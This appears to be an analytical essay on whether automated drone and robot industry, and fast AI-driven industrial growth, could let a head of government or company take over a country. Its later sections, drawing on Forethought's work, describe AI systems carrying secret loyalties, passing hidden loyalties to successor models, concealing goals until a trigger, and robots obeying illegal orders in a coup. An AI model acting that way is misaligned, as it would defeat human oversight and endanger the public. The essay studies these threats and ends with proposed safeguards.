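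### American and Chinese programmes

The United States has struggled to buy small drones in quantity. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026, according to Urbanski. It has also ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company. Western manufacturers are trying to avoid Chinese parts, but Taipei Times (2025) found that the resulting drones often cost more and are produced in much smaller numbers.

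China makes about 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to The Cipher Brief. *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion* (Singer and Van Oudenaren, 2025) argues that this civilian industry would give China an enormous advantage in a long war over Taiwan. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Urbanski repeats an estimate that China's civilian factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year on command, whereas TechRadar puts current Chinese output at about 2 million, mostly cheap civilian models. The larger figure is best treated as speculation, because a billion drones carrying one kilogram of explosive each would need a million tonnes of explosive, as well as motors and batteries.

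### Autonomy at the front

FPV drones cause about 60 per cent of Russian losses, according to Ukraine's security council, but a typical strike still involves several people. Reconnaissance drones send video to a command post, where staff watch for movement and choose targets. A pilot then flies an FPV drone towards the target. Increasingly, software takes over for the last few hundred metres and follows a target the pilot has selected, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link.

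Ukraine also makes tens of thousands of ground robots a year, and its defence ministry says they take over soldiers' work at the front. Most military robots scout, clear mines or carry supplies. Advanced weapons still need crews, and Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, told Forces News that drones help these weapons get through to their targets but do not replace them.

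### What a domestic chain would lack

No country is close to full closure. Robot joints need the same magnets as drone motors, so a country would need a supply of magnets before it could replace its workers with robots. Urbanski puts China's share of magnet production at 90 to 98 per cent. After China tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025, shortages nearly stopped some German car-parts production and halted work on Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, urges Western governments to stockpile rare earths from outside China and pay for new supply chains.

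China's main gap is in advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which contain German mirrors and lasers. Export controls keep these machines out of China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made working chips. China also imports most of its iron ore.

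This gap would limit China's AI more than its drones. Small drones can fly on older chips, which China makes in bulk, but training the most capable AI takes large numbers of advanced chips. The United States, by contrast, designs the leading AI chips but relies heavily on Taiwan to make them, on China for magnets, and on Japanese and European companies for most of its factory robots.

### Why one automated step is weak evidence

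A factory without assembly workers can still depend on thousands of people elsewhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that a batch of drones takes 1,000 hours of human work, with 100 in final assembly and 900 in mining, refining, parts, repair and transport. Automating assembly completely would save only 10 per cent of the labour. Companies also tend to automate the easiest steps first, so success with those steps is weak evidence of how hard the others will be.

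The same applies to targeting. Software that selects a target may replace a few seconds of a pilot's attention, but people still have to charge the battery, fit the warhead and drive to the launch site. If automation leaves only a few of these people, they may become more powerful, like the ten engineers in the earlier example whom a ruler could not replace. Stockpiles somewhat reduce a ruler's dependence on workers. A ruler with 100,000 working drones could withstand a strike by factory workers for a while, but not one by the crews who maintain and launch the drones.

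### Does automation need more people?

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues that military AI makes armed forces more reliant on people. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the value of good data and of judgement about what to predict and how to act on it. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but someone has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

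The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* explains that companies such as Amazon and Uber collected a great deal of data and made deliberate choices about what to predict. Lindsay doubts that armies can do the same, because wars are rare, enemies deceive and adapt, and commanders and politicians disagree about what they want. He therefore expects automation to work best in logistics and administration, but even there he expects it to create more work in managing data, repairing systems and settling disputes.

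Part of his case comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas observed that military software became reliable only after people had fixed it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile-defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

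The war in Ukraine partly supports Lindsay's argument. Engineers and technicians there are constantly redesigning drones, and each new jamming method adds to their work. But the war has also produced the data he thought would be scarce. Urbanski says it has generated the largest collection of battlefield telemetry in history, and Britain has signed a deal with Kyiv to use battlefield data in developing AI drone swarms. Lawfare adds that militaries are not adopting AI as slowly as some writers expect the private sector to. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in starting its operations in Iran.

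Lindsay's argument also applies mainly to today's AI. He dismissed AGI as science fiction, but if it arrived, it could also manage the data and plan the repairs. Someone would still have to decide the war's aims, though in a dictatorship that might take only one person. Lindsay expects AI to suit domestic repression better than war, because a surveillance state has plenty of data and its leaders agree on what they want. His argument is therefore much less reassuring about a ruler's power at home than about wars between states.

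Nobody collects comparable figures for every stage, so the levels of automation below are rough judgements.

| Stage | Level of automation | Main human role | Main outside dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | High for haulage at some large mines, lower elsewhere | Blasting, repair, remote supervision | Heavy vehicles and spare parts; ore itself for many countries |
| Refining | High in normal running | Sampling, process control, repair | Chinese rare-earth and lithium processing |
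| Chip making | Very high for moving and processing wafers | Process engineering, equipment service | Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese plants |
| Machine tools | High for cutting, moderate for set-up | Programming, set-up, inspection | Precision parts and controllers, often Japanese or German |
| Drone assembly | Low to moderate | Wiring, soldering, testing, redesign | Chinese motors, magnets, batteries and electronics |
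| Maintenance | Very low | Finding faults and replacing parts | Spare parts and manufacturers' technicians |
| Transport | Moderate inside warehouses, low between sites | Driving, loading, crewing ships | Fuel, foreign ports and shipping |
| Fighting | Moderate for navigation and final approach, low overall | Choosing targets, piloting, launch, repair | Communications links, imported chips and sensors |

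## How fast could automated industry grow and switch to making weapons?

If machines could do every human job in that chain, industrial output might double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. This estimate comes from models that assume full automation and calculate how fast factories could build more factories without waiting for workers. The models are not evidence that the necessary AI and robots will arrive.

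### Input-output tables and growth

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. Each column of an input-output table lists what one industry buys to make a dollar's worth of its product. The aluminium column includes electricity and ore, and the aircraft column includes aluminium.

Such a table shows how much work an order creates across the economy. If each dollar of output uses 50 cents' worth of other goods, then $100 million of tanks requires $50 million of steel, power and parts. Those require another $25 million of inputs, and so on, for a total of $200 million including the tanks. In 1945, according to Binder, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to work out how fast industry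 could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

To calculate growth, economists also need to know how much capital each industry holds, such as buildings, lathes and trucks. The von Neumann growth rate combines the two kinds of data. An economy that reinvests everything can grow at a rate *g* if

*x* ≥ *Ax* + (*g* + δ)*Bx*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the yearly output of each industry.
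- *A* records how much of each good the industries use up per unit of output, so *Ax* is everything they use up in a year.
- *B* records how much capital they need per unit of yearly output, so *Bx* is all the capital they hold.
- δ is the share of that capital that wears out each year.

Output therefore has to cover the inputs, the replacement of worn-out capital (δ*Bx*) and the new capital that growth requires (*gBx*). The von Neumann rate is the largest *g* that any mix of industries can achieve. At that rate every industry grows in step, because a shortage of any essential good would hold up the others. (The earlier version of the condition, *Bx* ≥ (1 + *g*)*Ax*, used the same letters differently, since it counted machines among the goods that go into a year's production and come out at the end.)

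With only one good, the condition reduces to

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − δ.

With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a factory system that makes 100 units a year uses up 50 of them and owns capital worth 50 units, of which 5 wear out each year. That leaves 45 units for expansion, so the system's growth rate *g* is 45/50, or 0.9 a year. New machines start producing as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, or about nine months.

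If people consume half of the 50 units left after inputs, only 20 remain for expansion. Growth falls to 0.4 a year and doubling takes about 21 months. Growth would fall by the same amount if people consumed nothing but each unit of output needed twice as much machinery.

Today's economies, limited by their supply of workers, reinvest far less. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and invest the rest, mostly to replace things that have worn out.

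### Binder's estimate

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies the method to the United States, using tables for 398 industries, official figures on their buildings and equipment, and surveys of how intensively plants operate. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy neither trades nor consumes anything.

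In his model, the economy has to build the robots and computers that replace its workers. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. He also uses a rough estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, which could be a hundred times too high or too low. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers.

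His central result is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means doubling in less than eleven months. This assumes plants run day and night, stopping only for maintenance. The table gives his annual growth rates as he adds further costs, with each row including the costs in the rows above it.

| Added to the model | Plants run as they do now | Day and night, with maintenance | Plants never stop |
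|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At Binder's central prices, the cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth. A tenfold rise in that cost, however, reduces his central growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half. His calculations don't support the claim in his later essay that even a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly.

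Delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. In the table, equipment takes one month to become useful and structures take six. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If structures took two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 even with no delay for equipment.

Most metals would remain affordable through several doublings, but oil would not stay cheap. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would reduce growth to 0.45 a year, and nuclear power would reduce it to 0.50, both at projected 2030 costs and before any construction delays. The table's third row is meant to account for both this switch and poorer ores, but it lowers growth only to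 0.70, so the later rows are probably too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder also conceded to a reader that four hours of storage would not get a factory through the night. He estimates that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

The last row matters most for the question of power. If nobody consumed anything, the economy would double in about a year. Under a standard economic assumption about how much people would save, doubling takes 2.2 years in the central case. A government that was preparing for war, or that could ignore its citizens, might reinvest more and so grow its economy faster than a country whose people expected to share in the gains.

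### The slow start

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of output for rapid growth. Machinery accounts for 1.1 per cent of US output but would account for 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from under 5 per cent to almost 20 per cent. Until there are enough machine-tool plants, an economy geared to businesses such as restaurants and clothing shops can make only limited use of its robots.

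In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from one mix to the other while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals can double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly, because power stations need a lot of capital and everything else needs power. If the country invests half its output and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output wouldn't help, because there aren't enough plants that make capital goods.

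These years begin only once machines can do every job. Investors might also hesitate at first, or early automated building might go badly, and either would add time. But industry may automate a good deal before AGI arrives and so start from a better position.

A simpler calculation in the same part suggests that a controller could start small. It supposes that investors build a separate automated economy beside the ordinary one and reinvest everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent of national income a year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. For the United States, 0.1 per cent is around $30 billion a year, which one large company could afford. But the calculation assumes that nobody taxes the investors, splits up their holdings or refuses to sell them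 machines during those twelve years.

### Faster methods and cheaper power

Factories designed for robots could grow faster than factories designed for people but run by robots. They would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year.

Some of the methods that would help automated industry grow faster are old. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is wasteful at today's wages but would make sense with cheap robots. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment, and by the series' estimate this has more than halved the rate at which its capital could reproduce itself. The third part combines several such changes and gets a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year,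 or a doubling time of four to eight months. It is, by its own description, a "grab bag" of effects, some much less certain than others.

The fourth part deals with energy. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it, and this limits how fast an economy that relies on it can grow. In the model, solar power built with current technology has a payback time of about 1.6 years. A system of very thin panels, designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, could cut this to about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After allowing for the factories that make it and the time they take to build, the power system might double in 16 days.

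That limit applies only to power, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and might hold up everything else. In the model of today's technology, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the constraint. Unlike the one-year estimate, which is based on existing factories, the estimate of a few weeks is based on designs.

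### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier in Forethought's note *The Industrial Explosion*. They divide the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that let it watch the work and give advice. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, microscopic machines build things at close to the maximum speed that physics allows.

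"The Industrial Explosion" suggests that an early stage, in which AI directs human workers, might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive, organising firms three times better and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. This seems too high, because better instructions would not let a steel mill that already runs near capacity make ten times as much steel. But this stage matters politically, since AI might increase arms production years before it replaces the people who could refuse to take part.

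For the second stage, they made two estimates of how fast robots and other machinery could double with present technology. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. They write that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of capital. These figures must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy that was worth roughly $26 trillion that year. The error does not affect the ratio, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to a year or less by assuming that AI would manage the factories much better than people do.

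The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, with expert direction, twice as productively, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then add the cost of building new factories quickly, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI design and management lower it to about one year. They trust this method less than the first, rightly, because the value of a robot's work would fall once robots were plentiful.

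The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting their first method, and Binder's series grew out of a project on which the same colleague did much of the early work. The appendix to Davidson and Hadshar's note also concludes that the initial doubling time is "a few years".

They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper. They guess, based on other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They use biology to estimate an eventual limit on the growth rate. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but it gives little guidance on how to build a factory that does.

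### What could slow it down

Chips are probably the most serious physical obstacle. Binder doubts that they would limit growth, because data centres account for only 0.5 per cent of output in his fastest-growing economy. But input-output tables average over whole industries, so they can obscure dependence on a machine that only one company knows how to make, such as ASML's lithography equipment. When readers raised this, he replied that expanding the industry's production could make up for long lead times, but admitted he had not studied the problem in detail. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that build and run chip plants and mine the materials for them. That would solve the problem only once robots could do some of the most exacting work in industry.

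Other tasks might resist automation too. Binder replies that people could do the remaining one task in 20 until output had grown twentyfold, but this assumes that workers are interchangeable, and a laid-off lorry driver cannot quickly learn to repair lithography machines. Binder also expects that somebody would have automated the last tasks by then. He may be right, but that is a forecast about technology that his tables cannot support.

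A list of objections compiled by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works) also includes limits to automation. Another is that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. Davidson and Hadshar point out that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. However, those industries could draw workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, and an economy doubling as a whole would have no such outside supply.

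Governments could ban the expansion or slow it with permits. Binder thinks these restrictions would fail in the long run, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but the few countries with the necessary chips and engineers could still delay the expansion by ten years, which could determine who controls the resulting industry.

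Demand seems to be a weaker limit on growth. When a reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day, Binder answered that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. Consumers might well lose interest after that, but military rivals might keep wanting more weapons, since each side's demand depends on how many the other has.

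Many economists expect far less growth from AI. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. If so, Acemoglu's estimate for tools that help with some tasks is compatible with the higher estimate for machines that do everything.

Economists who accept full automation still disagree about how much growth would follow, so Binder goes too far when he claims that any forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation will not happen. In a RAND simulation, growth averages 3.8 percentage points a year higher when AI can replace workers completely than when it only assists them. That is large by historical standards but far below a yearly doubling. Part of the gap may come from measurement. RAND reports gross domestic product,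 which counts goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output, and prices would collapse if machines made everything.

None of these calculations gives a probability. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, to the Effective Altruism Forum liked the work but wrote that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence that a shortage of machinery would not by itself keep growth at today's pace, but they don't show when robots will be able to do repairs such as rebuilding a pump.

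### From civilian goods to weapons

Fast industrial growth affects military power only if the factories can make weapons. The best-known example of factories switching to weapons is the United States in the Second World War. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for production of 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft that year, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944.

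Aircraft output grew sixteenfold in four years, an average of one doubling a year. The resemblance to Binder's growth rate is a coincidence. The aircraft industry expanded by hiring the unemployed, bringing women into factories and taking materials from civilian production. It was nearing the limit of its growth by 1944, whereas a self-reproducing industry could in principle keep growing.

Conversion was also slower than the yearly totals suggest. Carmakers built more than 3 million cars in 1941 and were reluctant to give up a good market. The government stopped civilian car production only in February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. Much of what people call conversion was building new plants. Chrysler began building a tank plant near Detroit in September 1940 and completed its first tank the following April. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run in spring 1941 and produced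 its first complete bomber in September 1942, but didn't reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944.

Automation would remove some of these delays. Willow Run had to recruit, train and house tens of thousands of people, many of whom soon left. Shipyards got faster with practice, cutting the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard wartime freighter, from about 230 days to about 40 by 1943. Once one robot had learned to weld a hull, its owner could copy the skill to every other robot overnight. AI could also redraw designs for mass production much faster than Ford's engineers could.

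Factories would still need retooling to make weapons, but it would take less time. A general-purpose robot arm might move from fitting car seats to wiring drones after a change of software, but a die that stamps car doors can't stamp anything else, so a new one has to be made. A shortage of machine tools held up many arms programmes in the 1940s. An economy built for rapid growth would have far less trouble with such shortages, because it would already produce much more of what weapons are largely made of. In Binder's model, machinery, metals, electronics and vehicles would account for about 43 per cent of its output, compared with under 6 per cent of US output now.

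Other delays would remain. Concrete has to set and chemical plants have to start up safely. Car factories could not make explosives in 1942, so the government built new plants. An automated country with billions of drone motors but no explosives would face the same problem. New weapons also need testing against real defences, and fast production does not stop an enemy from making a warehouse full of drones obsolete by changing its jamming.

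A ruler with such an industry would also have to choose between growing and arming, because weapons don't add to productive capacity. Suppose the owner of the one-good economy from earlier begins with 50 units of capital. Spending half the net output on weapons for three years yields about 145 units of weapons, but putting everything into growth for two years and then making only weapons in the third yields about 270. Binder cites a general result of this kind, the turnpike theorem, which holds that over a long enough period the best plan is to expand in the fastest-growing mix of goods first and switch to the desired product near the end, whatever that product is.

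But the patient owner has no weapons for the first two years, while the other has about 30 units after one year. A ruler who feared an attack would have to arm earlier and grow more slowly. Rivals would also struggle to recognize the patient strategy, since a country building up for war would look much like one seeking prosperity until shortly before the switch.

Unified control would speed up the switch to making weapons. To mobilize American industry for World War II, Roosevelt had to win over Congress, sign contracts with companies that preferred to make cars, and bargain with unions. In 1943, about half a million coal miners went on strike, and the government seized the mines to maintain the coal supply. The owner of a fully automated industry could order the switch without needing agreement from legislators, other companies, or workers.

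## Could the head of a government or company use it to take over a country?

A head of government could probably take over a country with much less than a full production chain from mine to weapon, because the state could buy obedient robots instead of making them. The head of a company would also need the factories, and the government would have to leave the company alone for long enough. Neither could do it with today's machines, which still depend on people at almost every stage.

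### How soldiers choose a side

A small part of the army usually begins a coup, and the rest of the army determines whether it succeeds. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of coup attempts fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else is about to do. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the common views that coups resemble battles or violent elections. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers in the middle of a coup can rarely tell whether it is working, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

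A small calculation, which is not Singh's own, shows the consequence. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, *L* the cost of ending up on the losing side, and *d* the value the officer places on standing by the lawful government. Backing the coup has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and backing the government has an expected cost of *pL* − *d*. The officer therefore backs the coup if

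*p* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*).

With the invented values *L* = 10 and *d* = 2, an officer who prefers the current government still joins the coup if he or she thinks it has more than a 60 per cent chance of success. If *d* is larger than *L*, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so the officer never joins.

Coup plotters therefore spend much of their effort persuading other soldiers that they have already won, and defenders try to persuade them of the opposite. In February 1981, armed civil guards seized the Spanish parliament with the deputies inside, and many regional commanders waited to see what their colleagues would do. After midnight, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to uphold the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day.

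A minority of an army can win if the rest fail to coordinate against it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a third of an army would lose to two thirds that knew they were all on the same side, but that a tenth might succeed if the others were unsure what their colleagues thought and nobody wanted to be the first to resist. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

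Coups of this kind have been common, but not in established democracies. Singh found at least one attempt in 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent of those in Latin America, according to Lawfare. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be as well. Davidson thinks those countries are more exposed to an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the courts, legislators and officials who could restrain him. His main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

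### What machines would change

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need to win soldiers over. A robot built to obey one commander would do so whichever side was winning, so the calculation above would not apply to it. They assume robots that could fully replace soldiers, and AI much better than today's that would outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking.

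"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three conditions that would make a coup more likely. The first is that AI systems in an army or ministry are openly loyal to a single leader. The second is secret loyalty, where AI systems seem to serve an institution but would obey someone else at a critical moment. The head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this, because AI systems will increasingly build their own successors and could pass a hidden loyalty on to them. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it for political strategy, cyberattacks or weapons research. Each condition can help bring about the others. For example, a company head whose AI workforce obeys only him could tell it to put secret loyalties into the next model.

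There is little evidence for secret loyalties so far. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. Building such deception into a major company's main model would also take a lot of work by people who might object. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over the research, though it accepts that detection methods will improve as well.

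A plotter would not need to control every machine either. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says 10 per cent might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's logic to software, and it suggests that the default behaviour of the machines the plotter doesn't control matters about as much as how many the plotter does control.

### Taking control of an automated army

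The simplest route for a head of government is to make sure the state's robots obey him. Many presidents are already commanders-in-chief, so they can demand this without seeming to plot anything. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

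Military robots could be made to obey a head of government even if nobody was planning a coup. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If a robot replaces the operator, somebody has to decide whether the robot should make legal judgements itself, and officers may not trust it to. Davidson points out that current law might allow the United States to program military robots just to follow the president. American soldiers, by contrast, are strongly opposed to breaking the law, and he thinks they would give a president very little help with a coup.

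People outside the chain of command could also gain control of an automated army, either by selling it systems that are secretly loyal to them or by hacking it. Both routes would be easier if most of the robots ran on software from one source, because they would share the same flaws. All these routes require the state to have automated its forces first.

AI could help a leader take over a country even if the army stayed human. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With enough obedient AI officials, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving his allies alone. He could also use them to replace the people in institutions meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. This requires less technology than a robot army and resembles what elected autocrats already do, so it is probably the nearer danger.

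### Building a new force

The alternative is to build weapons outside the regular armed forces. At present this is slow and hard to hide, because it takes many people and any of them might talk. If machines did the research and manufacturing, far fewer people would know about it, and production could be much faster. Integrated autonomous production would therefore matter more for this route than for any other.

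A head of government would start with the advantages of a budget, the right to keep military projects secret and the legal authority to own weapons. Forethought suggests that he might misuse procurement to build a personal guard. Rulers have often kept a loyal force separate from the main army, as Saddam Hussein did with the Republican Guard, but they had to recruit its members and keep them happy. A ruler with an automated guard would not have to do either. The guard would not have to defeat the army if it looked strong enough that most officers stayed in their barracks.

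The head of a company has no right to a private army, so would have to start with civilian industry. In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, a company's AI automates its own development, then other office work, then physical work. The company replaces all its employees, takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make small armed drones, uses them against military and government leaders, and declares himself acting head of state.

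Several of these steps are doubtful, above all the government's long wait before acting, but the order of events is useful. The chief executive has no plan for a coup while the factories are being built, and decides on one only when he is about to lose his company. An investigator in the early years would therefore see the company's growing capacity but find no conspiracy.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a longer conflict between companies and states, as a story about what might go wrong rather than what is inevitable. By 2029 in this scenario, privately owned robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. Governments feel threatened, but political parties are divided over what to do about the robot companies, so legislatures pass nothing. Employees begin to believe that their employer can protect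 them better than their country can, and those who disagree resign.

In the story, the fighting starts almost by accident when a company destroys foreign spy drones at its plant and then, without permission, attacks their base abroad. Its government sends in the police, executives retaliate with a covert cyberattack, and the government responds with military force. Other robot companies become alarmed, and civil wars break out in several countries. At the end, a company releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

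The dates in this scenario look early, since it has humanoids doing almost any human job by 2027 and few work even in factories yet. Its account of the politics is more persuasive. The companies become dangerous because they no longer need outside suppliers, and the state still has the means to act but fails to because its members disagree about whether it should. No company in the scenario ends up governing a country.

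### Musk and the "robot army"

On a call with Tesla investors on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk said he worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" of the company's Optimus humanoids and that shareholders might then remove him, according to Electrek (2025). He said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, but not control. He was arguing for a pay package worth up to a trillion dollars, tied to targets that included a million robots. Futurism reported that he owned 13 per cent of Tesla and wanted 25 per cent. Shareholders approved the package two weeks after the call.

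The remark is weak evidence of any political ambition. Optimus is a civilian product, and "army" may have meant only a large number. Musk also says in Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) that he should not have so many votes "that I can't be fired if I go insane". But the exchange does show that company law and a shareholder vote would settle who commanded such a workforce. A million robots would be close to the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces, about 1.3 million. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, but that protects the public only if the robots then take orders from his successor.

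A company head who seized the capital would also find it harder than a president to keep power. Officials and officers are used to obeying a president and may be unsure whether a particular order is illegal, but they would know that an executive who had just appointed himself had no legal authority. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because too much of society would not cooperate with it. To avoid this, a company would need machines that could run much of the state and the economy as well as fight. A president and a company head working together would have fewer problems than either alone because they would have both the authority and the machines.

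### Would anybody stop it?

Factories, mines and power stations are hard to hide. Even in Binder's model, a separate automated economy that started small took about twelve years to double the country's output, which would give a government plenty of time to notice it. Forethought answers that a leading AI project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But someone would still have to build the plants and test the weapons. The better answer is that the plants would be making cars and household robots, so the government would see them and have no reason for alarm.

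The AI itself would be easier to conceal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies have their most advanced systems before anyone else can use them, and may increasingly keep those systems internal. They warn that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. More than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU laws they reviewed might already cover some internal use, depending on how courts interpret the word "deploy".

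A government that had missed the early signs could still take over a company quickly. President Truman seized the American steel mills overnight in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Private forces have also tended to depend on the state they might threaten. Wagner, a Russian military company that relied on the defence ministry for money and ammunition, marched on Moscow in June 2023. Few soldiers tried to stop it, but hardly any joined it, and its owner called off the march within a day. A government would need to act before a company had enough closure to do without supplies from the state.

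Acting early is also risky, because a government that seizes a robot company acquires its robots. The Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills two months after he seized them. Keeping them would have given him only steel, whereas a president who took over the leading AI company and its factories might end up with everything he needed for a coup. Forethought therefore warns against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers.

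Suppliers and competitors could also hinder a company's takeover attempt. A chip maker could stop deliveries, and rival AI companies could help the government detect hidden loyalties or defend its networks. Rivals can provide this help only while their abilities are similar to the company's. Forethought expects the number of such rivals to fall as training models becomes more expensive, and thinks one company could pull far ahead if AI began to speed up its own development.

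The last objection is that automation will remain incomplete for a long time, which would leave many people able to refuse. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, based partly on how long self-driving cars and delivery robots have taken.

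But a coup could happen before AI can sustain itself. The attempts in Spain and Russia were both over within about a day, and a robot guard could last that long without repairs. Engineers and maintenance crews who refused to work would be a serious problem for a ruler who wanted to stay in power for years, but they would have little effect on the first night. Refusal by soldiers and police would matter most at that point, so replacing them with robots would be more dangerous than automating factories.

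### Safeguards and how they could fail

Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough military robots to carry out a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of robots, as they do with soldiers, so that a general would have to give orders through them. Alternatively, moving a large group could require approval from several people, and a court could have a veto. Either arrangement would restore some of the chances to refuse an order that people lose when robots replace soldiers.

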